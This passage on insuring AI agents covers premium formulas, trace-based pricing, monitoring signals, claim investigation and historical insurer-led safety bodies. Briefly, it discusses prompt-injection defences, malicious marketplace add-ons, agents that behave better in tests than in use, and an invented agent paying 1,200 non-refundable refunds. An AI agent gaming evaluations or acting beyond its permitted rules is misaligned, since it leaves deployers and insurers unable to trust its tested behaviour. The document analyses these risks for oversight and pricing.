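- OpenAI's content moderation figures, including its reports of child abuse material;
- Anthropic's account bans and its own reports of such material;
- lawsuits over generative AI.

A rise in banned accounts could mean more misuse or better detection. None of the four series measures how often business agents make mistakes. The usage index mostly measures consumer use, through figures such as the number of people using ChatGPT, so AIUC counted business spending on models twice.

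AIUC recalculated the ratio after removing one or two series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 combinations. The exception removed both the incident database and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own figures, which are mostly missing for 2023. But this check can't detect a bias that the main series share. If journalists covered one failure in 100 in 2023 and one in 500 in 2025, the database's recorded incidents per use would fall by 80% even if AI had not improved. Trout and colleagues themselves suspect that underreporting is growing. The only comparison within a single company, between OpenAI's moderation figures and the number of ChatGPT messages, shows a fall of just 12.5% from 2024 to 2025.

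Trout and colleagues say the data are too noisy, and three years is too short a period, to support strong conclusions. They point out that the ratio does not measure how severe the incidents were. They think the worst incidents are becoming more costly, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. If incidents per use fell by 80% but the average incident cost five times as much, the expected loss per use would not change.

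The estimate does support charging by usage. An airline that uses its agent 20 times as much will have four times as many incidents, even if each use is 80% less likely to cause one. An insurer that based the premium on the airline's revenue would miss that increase.

### A price formula

Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for the premium:

Premium = (cost per claim × claims per task × number of tasks × safeguards × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

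The first three terms give the expected loss. The next three adjust it for how well the firm controls its agent, how risky its industry is, and the chance that one cause will produce claims under many policies at once. The table shows the calculation for an invented example, in which an agent performs two million tasks a year and causes one claim per 100,000 tasks, at an average cost of $15,000 per claim.

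| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | 2,000,000 ÷ 100,000 | 20 |
| Expected loss | 20 × $15,000 | $300,000 |
| Better safeguards than average | × 0.8 | $240,000 |
| Riskier sector than average | × 1.5 | $360,000 |
| Accumulation risk | × 1.25 | $450,000 |
| 10% profit margin | ÷ 0.9 | $500,000 |

The formula leaves out the insurer's running costs. If brokers' commission, staff and claims handling took another 25% of the premium, the insurer would have to divide by 0.65 instead of 0.9 and charge about $692,000.

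The 0.8 adjustment makes sense only if the claim rate comes from an average agent. If the insurer measured the rate by testing this agent with its safeguards switched on, the rate already reflects them, and the 0.8 adjustment would discount the premium a second time for them.

The claim rate matters most because insurers know least about it. An insurer might charge a $500,000 premium when the true rate is ten times lower or higher than it estimates.

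| Claims per 100,000 tasks | Expected claims | Correct premium | Result of charging $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | $50,000 | The customer pays ten times too much and probably leaves |
| 1 | 20 | $500,000 | The insurer makes its 10% margin |
| 10 | 200 | $5 million | The insurer loses about $4 million |

An insurer that thought all three rates equally likely would have to charge the average of the three premiums, $1.85 million. That is 37 times the correct price for the safest agents, so adverse selection would be severe.

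Errors of this size have happened with other new technologies. Trout and colleagues report that early nuclear insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report of the time estimated once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was roughly right. The insurers had few accidents to learn from, but their engineers inspected the plants.

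An insurer can discover a pricing mistake without losing much money if losses are frequent and reported quickly. At two million tasks a year, a rate of one claim per 100,000 tasks produces fewer than two claims in the first month, while a rate ten times higher produces about 17. The insurer could therefore start with a low limit and agree to revise the price after three months. This won't work for lawsuits, which may take years to arrive.

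Adjusting premiums to match early claims won't work for rare, large losses. Nineteen claims of $1,000 and one of $281,000 average $15,000. If the large claim doesn't happen in the first year, the insurer will see an average of $1,000 and may cut the premium far too much. To estimate the size of a loss that hasn't happened yet, Trout and colleagues suggest looking at similar human errors. For example, a chatbot that copies protected text exposes a firm to much the same legal risk as an employee who does. Red teaming can also help, for example by revealing the most sensitive data that attackers can extract.

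### Pricing each task from its log

A single price for two million tasks ignores large differences in the damage each could do. Changing the payment system could do far more damage than looking up a booking. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the loss separately for each combination of customer, task and trace. A trace is a log of the tools an agent used and the messages it sent. The customer matters because the same deletion could be harmless in a test database and ruinous in a bank's.

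Their method has five steps:

1. Software sorts each action in the trace into a type, such as reading, writing, deleting or paying.
2. It scores each action by how hard it is to undo, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent is, when it happens, and how clearly the logs would link it to a loss. The software multiplies the rest of the score by the difficulty of undoing the action, so reading a file scores zero.
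3. It combines the scores into one number for the trace, *R*, which is 60% the average score of all the actions and 40% the average of the worst fifth. This keeps a long series of harmless steps from hiding a dangerous one.
4. It converts *R* into the probability of a claim, *p*. The default formula is *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6*R*)).
5. It applies the terms of the insurance policy to get the amount the insurer should expect to pay.

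The last step uses this formula:

Expected payment = *p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)]

*S* is the damage, *D* the deductible, *C* the limit, and *ρ* the share the customer agrees to bear. The factor *v* reduces the expected payment when it is hard to prove that the agent caused the loss, and E is the average over possible loss sizes. Suppose a $200,000 loss has a 5% chance of occurring, and the policy has a $25,000 deductible, a $100,000 limit, a 20% customer share and a *v* of 0.9. The loss minus the deductible is $175,000, which the limit cuts to $100,000. The expected payment is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.8 × $100,000, or $3,600.

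In Xu and colleagues' example, a coding agent has to fix how a program reads dates and then convert a customer's live database. Eight of its ten actions are reads, tests or checks, which score zero. Editing the program scores 0.081, and converting the live database without a trial run scores 0.621. The trace gets an *R* of 0.29 and a claim probability of 22%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and an allowance for especially bad outcomes raises the premium to $12,324.

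Few customers would pay $12,324 to insure one database job. But the software can calculate the risk as the agent works and pause the agent just before the conversion. Xu and colleagues assume that an engineer's review costs $80, so it is worth paying for if it cuts the expected loss by more than about 1.2%.

The example also shows how much the price depends on scoring details. Xu and colleagues used only the worst action, although their definition specifies the worst fifth, which would be two of the ten actions. Averaging those two lowers the claim probability to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800.

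The default formula for *p* would give values far too high for most agents. It assigns a 4.7% chance of a claim to a trace in which the agent only reads files. Two million such tasks would produce about 95,000 claims, compared with 20 in the earlier example. Xu and colleagues say each kind of work needs its own version of the formula, fitted to cases with known outcomes. In customer service, fewer actions may even mean a higher chance of a claim, because the agent may have failed to help the customer. An insurer that priced refund agents with a formula fitted to coding agents could therefore set the highest premiums for the best refund agents.

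### Simulated losses and real traces

Xu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated set of customers. When every customer paid the same price, the average error was $17,700 per task. Prices based on the customer, task and trace reduced it to $569.

This result was much easier to achieve in the simulation than it would be with real customers. The simulation gave each task a hidden probability of failure, generated the trace from that probability with some random noise, and used the same probability to calculate the correct price. The result shows how accurate trace pricing could be if traces revealed risk this clearly, but not whether real traces do.

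Real traces were much less informative. Xu and colleagues tested whether their model could tell failed tasks from successful ones, using 5,000 logs from SWE-smith, a collection of coding agents' work. Given one of each, the model rated the failed task as riskier 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking by *R* alone gave only 55%. Converting *R* into a probability doesn't change which of two traces ranks higher (unless it reverses every ranking), so the 64% must depend on something besides *R*.

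They then used 1,000 of these real traces to compare ways of preventing losses. One rule required a review whenever the expected saving exceeded the review's cost. It intervened in 19% of tasks and cut the average loss in the worst 5% by 72%, to about $3,100. A simpler rule that stopped every deletion, database change and payment intervened in 26% of tasks and reduced that average to about $5,000. Changing the premiums without adding reviews did not reduce losses.

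The agents' actions in this test were real, but the dollar loss for each trace came from rules that Xu and colleagues wrote. They also assumed how much of the loss a review would prevent. The 72% therefore shows that their rule is good at finding the losses they assumed, not that a deployer who adopted it would lose 72% less in its worst cases.

An expert reviewed 300 of the assigned labels and accepted 295 unchanged, but she or he started from suggested answers, which makes agreement more likely. The expert found the reasoning behind the loss fully convincing in 54% of cases and partly convincing in the rest. Xu and colleagues accept that the review does not confirm the dollar amounts. They had no insurance claims involving agents to check the amounts against, and they present their results as a comparison of policies, not as prices an insurer could charge.

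In one simulation, accurate prices did not keep the insurer solvent. With a moderate extra charge for very large losses, premiums covered claims and costs in only 24% of portfolios. A much larger charge raised this to 80%, but fewer customers bought insurance. Even an insurer that understands each agent's risk still needs capital or reinsurance for bad years.

### Why a narrow job is easier to price

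A trace contains much more information than a product's name, so it should allow a more accurate price. But an insurer with few past claims can mistake coincidences for signs of risk. For example, three of its first ten claims might come from agents that sent an email before making a payment, purely by chance.

Xu and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions of their theorem, pricing by trace is more accurate than pricing by product once the number of comparable past cases passes a threshold. The threshold rises roughly in proportion to the number of features in a trace. If an insurer records five features for each step, a trace of up to ten steps has at most 50 features and a trace of up to 1,000 steps has at most 5,000, so the insurer needs roughly 100 times as many cases to price the longer traces.

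Insurers have reason to favor agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed kind of task and limited permissions. A refund agent that can only look up bookings and pay up to $500 will soon produce thousands of similar traces. A general office assistant might book travel one day and edit a contract the next, so its past behavior is less useful for predicting its future behavior. A defined role also helps after a loss, because the insurer can check whether the agent was doing the job the policy covers.

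The theorem gives conditions that are enough for trace pricing to work. Other methods might work without them, so the theorem doesn't prove that general-purpose agents are impossible to price. It also assumes that past and future cases are independent and come from the same process, and a new model or a shared defect would break that assumption. Xu and colleagues recommend reassessing the premium after a major model upgrade.

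### Using test scores in place of claims

AI agents change faster than insurers accumulate claims. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of the tasks coding agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, or grows about eightfold in a year.

Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to use performance evaluations as "quasi-actuarial data". A test measures the agent that the customer is about to use, while past claims give an average for agents that may no longer exist. Zhu (2026) is more cautious, saying in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that developers' evaluations help insurers understand how agents can fail but are not a record of losses. Zhu also points out that cyber insurers had to set prices from scenarios and exposure estimates before they had many claims.

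To set a premium from test results, an insurer has to estimate how often a failure leads to a claim. The refund agent that failed five of 5,000 tests has a failure rate of about 0.1%, which means 2,000 failures in two million tasks. If one failure in 100 leads to a claim, there will be 20 claims and the premium will be $500,000, as in the earlier example, but if one in ten does, there will be 200 claims and the premium will be $5 million.

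An insurer can learn that fraction from old claims but not from tests. The fraction depends mostly on whether customers notice mistakes, how the airline handles complaints and what courts decide, and these usually change more slowly than the model does. The insurer can therefore take the failure rate from this month's tests and the fraction from several years of complaints and claims, even if the models that caused them have since been replaced.

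This approach can fail when a new version of an agent makes different kinds of mistakes. Suppose the new version misquotes half as many fares but sometimes cancels a whole group's booking. Its failure rate would fall while its claims became more frequent and more expensive. For each type of failure, the insurer should separately estimate the fraction that lead to claims and the cost of those claims, and it should be wary of any type it has not seen before. The insurer also has to allow for agents that behave better in tests than in use.

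As claims come in, the insurer can combine them with the test results. Suppose it treats its initial estimate of one claim per 100,000 tasks as equivalent to five claims in 500,000 tasks. In the first year, the agent handles two million tasks and causes 40 claims. The combined estimate is 45 claims in 2.5 million tasks, or 1.8 per 100,000.

If the airline switches to a new model, the insurer might give the first year's experience a quarter of its full weight. If tests of the new model again suggest one claim per 100,000 tasks, the combined figure is 15 claims in a million tasks, or 1.5 per 100,000. Actuaries have long used this kind of calculation, but the weights are hard to choose for agents because insurers don't yet know how well test results predict claims or how much of one model's record applies to the next.

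Insurers of AI agents could copy a system from fire insurance. The Insurance Services Office scores American communities from 0 to 105.5 on their emergency communications, fire departments and water supply, and property insurers charge less where the score is better. Trout and colleagues imagine a similar score for agents, based on their safeguards, monitoring and test results. Its designers would at first have to guess how to weight each part, then correct the weights as claims arrived.

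### How large a discount has to be

According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' reports. Malpractice insurers gave anaesthetists 15% to 25% off for adopting recommended practices. Whether such a discount changes a firm's behaviour depends on how it compares with the cost of the precaution.

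Without the payment control, the deployer in the running example pays a premium of $100,000, not counting the insurer's expenses and profit. The control costs $30,000 a year, and an audit to prove that it works costs $20,000.

| Discount | Saving | Gain after paying for the control | Gain after paying for the control and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $25,000 | −$5,000 | −$25,000 |
| 40% | $40,000 | $10,000 | −$10,000 |
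| 60% | $60,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |

The control reduces the expected loss by 60%, so the insurer could afford the largest of these discounts. A 25% discount would not cover the cost of the control, even if the audit were free. A firm that already had the control would accept the 25% discount, but it would be rewarded for a precaution it had taken without the discount.

The same percentage discount saves more money for a customer with a larger premium. The firm with the $500,000 premium would pay $625,000 without the 0.8 factor for its safeguards, so it saves $125,000 a year. If those safeguards and their audit cost $50,000 a year, the 20% discount more than covers them. At that cost, even a 25% discount covers the expense only for firms whose premiums are above $200,000 before the discount. Insurers that want smaller firms to add safeguards need cheaper audits or larger discounts.

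Insurers could also combine a discount with partial cover. Without a discount, the running example's deployer would have to bear half of a $2 million loss, or $1 million, for the control to pay for itself. With a 25% discount, it would have to bear only a seventh, or about $286,000, which a firm that couldn't survive a $1 million loss might survive. This works only if the insurer can confirm cheaply that the control is in place.

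The discount should also depend on how reliable the control is. Trout and colleagues compare two defences against prompt injection. One is a filter that looks for suspicious text, but a creative attacker may get past it. The other, a design called CaMeL, keeps the agent's instructions separate from the material it reads, which guarantees protection against some attacks however they are worded. If both earned the same discount, most firms would buy whichever was cheaper.

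Uncertainty about a control reduces the discount an insurer can afford. Suppose the insurer thinks the payment control is equally likely to save $60,000 a year in claims or nothing. It can then offer at most $30,000, which just covers the control but not the audit. Evidence that raised its confidence in the $60,000 saving to 90% would let it offer $54,000, enough to cover both.

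## Watching the insured agent and settling claims

An insurer sets a premium for the agent it has tested, but the deployer can change that agent the next day. The refund agent in the pricing example handles two million tasks a year and has an expected loss of $300,000. If the airline doubles its workload on 1 July and switches to a model that causes 50% more claims per task, the expected loss for the second half of the year rises from $150,000 to $450,000. The year's total doubles to $600,000, and an insurer that asks about the agent only at renewal learns of the changes six months after they were made.

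Trout and colleagues describe yearly questionnaires as slow, rigid and binary. An airline would answer "yes" to "Does a person approve large payments?" whether that person catches bad payments or approves everything. Applicants also often answer wrongly, by mistake or on purpose.

A quick test before a policy is sold helps, but its results soon go out of date. Klaimee, a start-up that insures agents, says it scans public data about an agent, asks 30 questions about governance and runs more than 100 test probes within 24 hours. Even if an agent passed 100 representative tests, its failure rate could still be about 3%.

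### Signals an insurer could monitor

Many cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, and Trout and colleagues want insurers of agents to do something similar. The table draws on their list of useful data.

| Signal | What a change could mean | Who usually has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Earlier test results may no longer apply | Model provider and deployer |
| Number of requests | The agent has more chances to fail | Model provider and deployer |
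| Tool calls, especially payments and deletions | The agent has taken on riskier work | Deployer; the provider sees what the model asks for |
| Approvals and refusals by staff | Nobody is checking, or someone approves everything | Deployer |
| Requests blocked by the provider's filters | Someone is attacking the agent or using it in a new way | Model provider |
| Topics of the agent's answers, as totals | A support agent has started giving financial advice | Model provider |

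With these counts, an insurer could charge by use, as some car insurers do with devices that record how a customer drives. It could also notice when somebody has probably switched off the control that earned the discount, for example if staff approvals fall from 50 a day to none while large payments continue.

But none of these signals shows whether a particular refund was correct. Someone has to check a sample of conversations against the fare rules, which reduces customers' privacy. A clinic's conversations, for example, mention patients' illnesses, and an insurer that copies the conversations has to protect them. The clinic could instead send daily totals and release individual conversations only after a loss.

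An agent's instructions can also reveal how its builder made the product work, and the same insurer may cover the builder's competitors. The builder could instead send a hash of the instructions, a short code that changes whenever the text does. The insurer could then tell when the instructions change without being able to read them.

If insurers got data from model providers, small deployers would not have to install monitoring software. Trout and colleagues expect insurers and providers to form such partnerships after a first stage of frequent audits. But the provider may have caused the loss. If a policy excludes model failures, the claim could depend on the provider's records, and the provider would prefer to blame the deployer's instructions. The provider could also stop sharing data, and the insurer would have few alternatives because three companies supply most deployments. Deployers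 should therefore keep their own copies of the records.

### Harbor's plan to block bad decisions

Harbor, a start-up in San Francisco, wants to stop agents' mistakes as well as watch for them. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) reports that Harbor lists a company's agents and measures the risk of each. Harbor's software checks every decision the agents make against the company's rules and blocks any that break them. Harbor measures the risk again whenever an agent's model, tools or data change, and insures the risk that remains. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) adds that Harbor wants to back that risk with its own money.

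These are the company's plans and claims. Insurance Journal gives no policy limit and no figures on how many bad decisions the software has stopped. Harbor's $10 million would cover only five $2 million losses, so a buyer should ask who else backs the policy.

The idea does address a real gap. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found no standard cyber control that would have helped in 329 of them. Kenneally sorted the incidents herself, her company plans to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, and many of the incidents did not involve agents. But her finding fits the refund agent well, because passwords and software patches can't show whether an agent with permission to pay refunds should have paid a particular refund.

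Software can easily enforce "no refund above $500", but to enforce "no refund the customer has no right to" it must interpret the fare rules, which is the task the agent got wrong. An insurer also has a reason to block too much, because it pays for bad refunds but not for customers who leave after waiting for a valid one. If the agent approves 200,000 valid refunds a year and the software stops 1% of them, 2,000 customers have to wait. The airline should keep control of the rules and review what the software blocks.

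### An insurer that posts a stake

Harbor sells to companies that run their own agents. *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026; first posted in December 2025) proposes a system for customers who hire agents over the internet and may know nothing about the agents' owners. The insurer locks up money, called a stake, and loses it if a customer proves that the agent misbehaved.

An invented example, in which a customer hires an agent to buy office equipment, shows the steps:

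1. The insurer examines the agent, charges a premium, posts a $5,000 stake and issues a signed certificate. The agent's owner puts down a $500 deposit, which works as a deductible.
2. The customer checks the certificate before hiring the agent, and can insist on a minimum amount of cover.
3. The agent misuses $2,000 of the customer's money. The customer files a claim with evidence and a small bond, and the insurer checks the agent's private logs before paying or refusing.
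4. If the insurer refuses, the customer can post a further $500 bond, which the insurer has to match. An independent verifier then decides. If the claim is valid, the customer gets $2,000 from the stake. The losing side forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's $300 fee.

The owner gives the insurer access to the logs in exchange for cover, so the logs don't have to be public. Hu and Chen suggest keeping them in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't easily read or alter.

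Hu and Chen reason backwards from the last step. If the insurer refuses a valid claim, the customer will escalate it, because the verifier will side with the customer. The insurer expects this, so it pays at once. Paying costs it $1,500 after it keeps the owner's deposit, while refusing and losing would cost it $2,800 and damage its reputation. The owner therefore expects that cheating would lose it the deposit and future business. If cheating would gain the owner $2,000, that future business has to be worth more than $1,500 to deter it. When these conditions hold, agents behave honestly and hardly anyone needs the verifier.

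One of their conditions mistakenly counts the loss twice. Under it, a customer will escalate a valid claim if twice the loss plus the bond exceeds the verifier's fee. With a $100 loss, a $50 bond and a $200 fee, the condition holds, but a customer who had to pay the fee would spend $200 to gain $150. The correct test is whether the loss plus the bond exceeds the fee. If the loser pays the fee, as the rules require, escalating a valid claim is always worthwhile.

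The model assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. In the $2,000 example, someone with a false claim would gain $2,500 if it succeeded and lose $800 if it failed, so false claims become profitable once the verifier accepts more than about 24% of them.

The model also assumes that agents choose to misbehave for gain. An agent that misreads a fare rule gains nothing, so the threat of losing a deposit can't deter the mistake, though it might lead the owner to test the agent better. The threat of losing future business is also weaker for an owner who can easily return under a new name.

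Hu and Chen also assume that the stake is at least as large as the loss. An insurer that locks up $2 million for each of a thousand agents needs $2 billion, although expected claims for the pool in the first example were only $40 million a year. At a cost of 5% a year, the locked money would add $100,000 to each premium, more than twice the expected loss per agent. The extra money would better protect customers if many agents failed at once, but few deployers would pay that much.

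Hu and Chen call their proposal a design pattern and have not tested it with real agents. They acknowledge that trusted hardware has security flaws and that an insurer could collude with an agent's owner. The design looks most useful for small jobs between strangers, where a lawsuit would cost more than the loss.

### A claim for 1,200 wrong refunds

An ordinary insurer has to investigate claims without an error-free verifier. In one invented case, an airline switches its refund agent to a new model on a Monday. The same day, an employee adds an instruction never to leave an upset customer without an offer. For six days, the agent pays 200 refunds a day, averaging $400 each, to customers whose tickets were not refundable. Each payment is below the agent's $500 limit. An accountant notices the refunds on Saturday evening.

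The airline has paid out $480,000 and gets $80,000 back from customers. Its policy has a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, treats errors with the same cause as one claim, and excludes faults of the underlying model. If the exclusion doesn't apply, the insurer owes $375,000. An alert on the daily number of refunds could have stopped the agent after one day, when the wrong refunds came to $80,000.

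The airline calls the insurer's emergency line. A technician pauses the agent, copies the logs before changing anything, and restores the previous version. Trout and colleagues say few firms yet offer this kind of help, although cyber insurers have long kept lawyers and investigators on call.

The airline may also notify its cyber insurer, but nobody broke into its systems. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that some insurers may not treat a costly decision as a cyber event if the agent was acting as designed. The claim therefore depends on the AI policy and its exclusion.

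The airline blames the new model, perhaps without knowing about the exclusion. The model's developer blames the airline's instructions. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes the same kind of dispute between a business and its supplier. The adjuster, who investigates the claim for the insurer, can test both explanations by replaying a sample of the conversations with each combination of model and instructions. The replay uses copies of the airline's tools, so it issues no real refunds. The adjuster repeats each conversation several times because a model can give different answers to the same question. The table shows three possible results, as the share of replays that end in a wrong refund.

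| Replay | Instructions at fault | Model at fault | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old instructions | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| New model, old instructions | 1% | 58% | 2% |
| Old model, new instructions | 58% | 1% | 3% |
| New model, new instructions | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The insurer pays if the instructions were at fault and refuses if the model was. If the failure needed both changes, payment depends on the policy's wording. The policy could define a model fault as an error that the new model makes often even with the last instructions the airline tested. Under that definition, the second row is enough to decide the claim, and the insurer pays when the failure needed both changes.

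The adjuster should also check the fare rules the agent looked up, because an outdated file would make a good model give bad answers. Trout and colleagues also suggest running the model without the deployer's software. Examining the model's internal workings is less practical because researchers disagree about how reliable the methods are and developers want to protect their secrets.

An investigation like this could cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is reasonable for a $375,000 claim but not for a $20,000 one. An insurer could agree in advance to pay small claims whether or not the model was at fault.

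### The logs an adjuster needs

| Record | What it helps establish | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings for each conversation | Which model to replay | The adjuster can't separate the model from the instructions |
| Every version of the instructions, with dates and approvals | What changed, and who approved it | The adjuster has to rely on employees' memories |
| Everything the agent read, including copies of web pages | Whether it used outdated rules or met a hidden instruction | The page may have changed since |
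| Tool calls, add-ons and results | What the agent did, and with which software | Bank records show the payments but not the reasons |
| Alerts, approvals and the time of shutdown | Whether the promised controls worked, and how fast staff reacted | Nobody can tell which losses staff could have prevented |
| Tests from before the change | Whether the airline ignored a warning | The airline's account is hard to check |

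The log should include an agent's add-ons because they can be malicious. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes a review of ClawHub, a marketplace for add-on skills. The review found 341 malicious exploits affecting more than 9,000 installations.

Even perfect logs won't allow a replay if the provider has withdrawn the old model. A deployer could ask its provider to keep old versions available for investigations, at least until the deadline for claims has passed.

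In American law, the policyholder generally has to prove a loss that the policy covers, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. If the airline can show the wrong refunds but nobody can tell what caused them, the insurer will probably have to pay. Trout and colleagues therefore consider a model-fault exclusion effectively unenforceable unless the insurer requires good logs. Without that requirement, a deployer might even be better off keeping poor ones. An insurer that does require good logs may be able to refuse a claim if they are missing, so the deployer should test before a loss that it can retrieve them.

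### False answers and lapsed controls

The adjuster also finds that nobody was approving refunds above $300, although the airline's application said a person approved every one. That control would have caught many of the $400 refunds.

If the control never existed, the answer was false. An American insurer can generally cancel a policy from the beginning if a false answer affected its decision to sell it, though state laws differ on whether an honest mistake is enough. The insurer would then return the airline's premium but would not cover the refunds.

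If the control existed in January and staff switched it off in June, the answer was true. The insurer can then refuse payment for the lapse only if the policy required the airline to keep the control running. Such a condition gives the airline a good reason to maintain the control, but it can be too broad. If the airline had instead missed a training course on suspicious emails, refusing $375,000 would not make refunds safer. A fairer policy would refuse payment only for losses that the missing control would have prevented.

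Monitoring should make these disputes rarer. If the insurer sees approvals fall to zero in June, it can warn the airline and give it, say, ten days to restore them. It should not be able to keep collecting premiums without warning the airline and then refuse a claim in August. A buyer should get that rule into the policy before agreeing to share data, because otherwise the insurer may use the data mainly to deny claims.

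### Investigations that nobody writes down

An insurer learns little from a failure if the policyholder's lawyers keep the findings secret. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others about what happens after a cyberattack. American law lets a firm keep many communications with its lawyers out of court, so lawyers often hire the technical investigators and control what they write.

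None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a written final report, and about half usually told investigators not to produce one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Lawyers became more cautious after court rulings in 2020 made them doubt that they could keep reports confidential.

Insurers almost never received written findings, even when they paid for the investigation. They usually got a phone call instead, and some complained that the information was wrong or too vague to improve their underwriting. Lawyers feared that sharing a report would let the victims' lawyers see it, or give the insurer grounds to deny the claim or raise the premium. Insurers had reasons to accept this, because they would also pay for any lawsuit and could lose customers by demanding more.

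Interviews can't show how common these practices are, and Schwarcz and colleagues did not measure whether firms without reports suffered more attacks afterwards. But firms using AI agents would have much the same incentives. One lawyer was happy to order a full report when an attack had affected nobody outside the firm, because there was little risk of anyone seeing it. The airline that overpaid its own customers might therefore investigate openly, while a clinic whose agent harmed patients would have much more reason to avoid a written report.

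Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the investigation's confidentiality whether or not a lawyer runs it, while requiring firms to disclose specific technical evidence. Insurers could do part of this by contract. Trout and colleagues recommend requiring a structured report before settling a major claim, and Schwarcz and colleagues heard of a few cyber insurers that had demanded reports before paying. If reinsurers made every insurer set this condition, no single insurer would lose customers by doing so. Routine logs also help because they are created before lawyers get involved.

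### Turning a claim into a better test

Trout and colleagues warn that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices and standards, when much of it may be out of date. The airline's insurer could act within days, before it settles the claim, by removing the customers' names from the failed conversations and replaying them on the other refund agents it covers. If 40 of 500 agents make the same mistake, the insurer can warn their deployers before they lose money.

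The insurer should also send its findings to whoever writes the standard. These should cover the airline's decisions as well as the technical fault, since nobody reran the refund tests after changing the instructions. The standard's writers could then require those tests after every such change and an alert when refunds rise sharply. One claim is weak evidence for a costly new rule, but the replays would show whether the problem was common.

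As of early December 2026, no insurer appears to have publicly described paying a claim for a particular AI agent's mistake. The closest evidence is a survey by the broker Gallagher. Insurance News reports that one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the past year, and that insurance fully covered just over half of the claims. The survey concerned AI in general, and the report gives no details of individual payments.

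Insurers may have paid claims involving AI agents confidentially or under older policies that don't mention AI. Until they publish some, buyers can't tell how insurers apply the new AI exclusions. A firm choosing a policy should ask the insurer how many such claims it has received, how many it has paid, and why it refused the others.

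## Checking whether insurance makes insured firms safer

Insured firms may be no safer than uninsured ones, even when the insurer tests their AI agents, prices the risk and investigates failures. Insurance gives a firm less reason to take care, and the insurer's checks may only offset that effect. Scholars disagree about how often insurers make firms safer overall, and most of their evidence comes from older industries.

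### Regulation or damage control

In their Cato Institute article *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers could regulate some kinds of safety better than governments do. They reason that an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, whereas a government agency doesn't pay for the accidents. An agency also usually has to require a precaution of everyone or no one, while an insurer can offer a discount and let each customer decide whether the precaution is worth its cost. Insurers also gain when one customer's precaution protects the others. For example, LoJack, a transmitter for tracing stolen cars, helps deter theft of other people's cars too. Few owners would pay for that wider benefit, but insurers that cover many cars often give a 20% discount for the device.

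The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply that most of this only restores precautions that firms would take if they were uninsured. In their view, the discount in the running example only gets the deployer to buy a payment control that it would have bought without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz think insurers face serious obstacles to reducing harm below the level it would reach without insurance.

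One obstacle is competition. As Trout summarises their argument, an insurer that makes a customer safer may lose the benefit to a rival. Suppose an insurer spends $40,000 teaching a deployer to run its agent safely, and this cuts expected claims by $15,000 a year. The insurer has to keep the customer for almost three years to recover its money. If a rival notices the improvement after one year and wins the customer with a lower premium, the first insurer has lost $25,000. The safer firm might also decide that it no longer needs insurance.

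Liability insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout cites research finding that employment liability insurers mostly coached employers to avoid lawsuits, and that insurers of company directors often did little to prevent misconduct.

### Electrical products and cars

In the 1890s, fire insurers faced a new hazard in electric wiring. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, the engineer William Henry Merrill inspected electrical installations at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. A year later he founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) with money from local insurance associations. UL wrote safety standards and tested products against them. Retailers and wholesale buyers came to expect its mark, and electrical codes later required some products to be certified by UL or a similar body. Because the associations shared the cost and every insurer could use the results,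 no insurer had to worry that its rivals would benefit from research it alone had paid for.

It is harder to show that UL's insurers reduced fires. Trout and colleagues point to the 27% fall in home electrical fires between 1996 and 2019. UL's 1996 standard covered devices that cut off the current when a wire sparks, and government engineers estimated that these could prevent at least half of electrical fires. But electrical codes apply mainly to new wiring, so most homes probably still lacked the devices in 2019. Safer appliances may explain some of the fall. By 1996 UL was also funded by fees from the companies whose products it tested, so even a fall due entirely to the new devices would be weak evidence that insurers reduced fires.

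Car insurers set up a similar body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crashes new cars and publishes ratings. Manufacturers redesign their cars to score better, regulators can then raise the legal minimum, and the IIHS makes its tests harder. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999. They attribute much of the drop to design changes prompted by the ratings. This is plausible because the ratings reward specific features such as a strong roof, but federal rules on roof strength also became stricter and more cars had side airbags, which could also explain some of the drop.

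Trout also links insurers' work to a 90% fall in American road deaths per mile over the 20th century. Insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety only after the Second World War, so it can't have caused the earlier part of the fall. Better roads, better medical care, seat belts and laws against drunk driving also saved lives.

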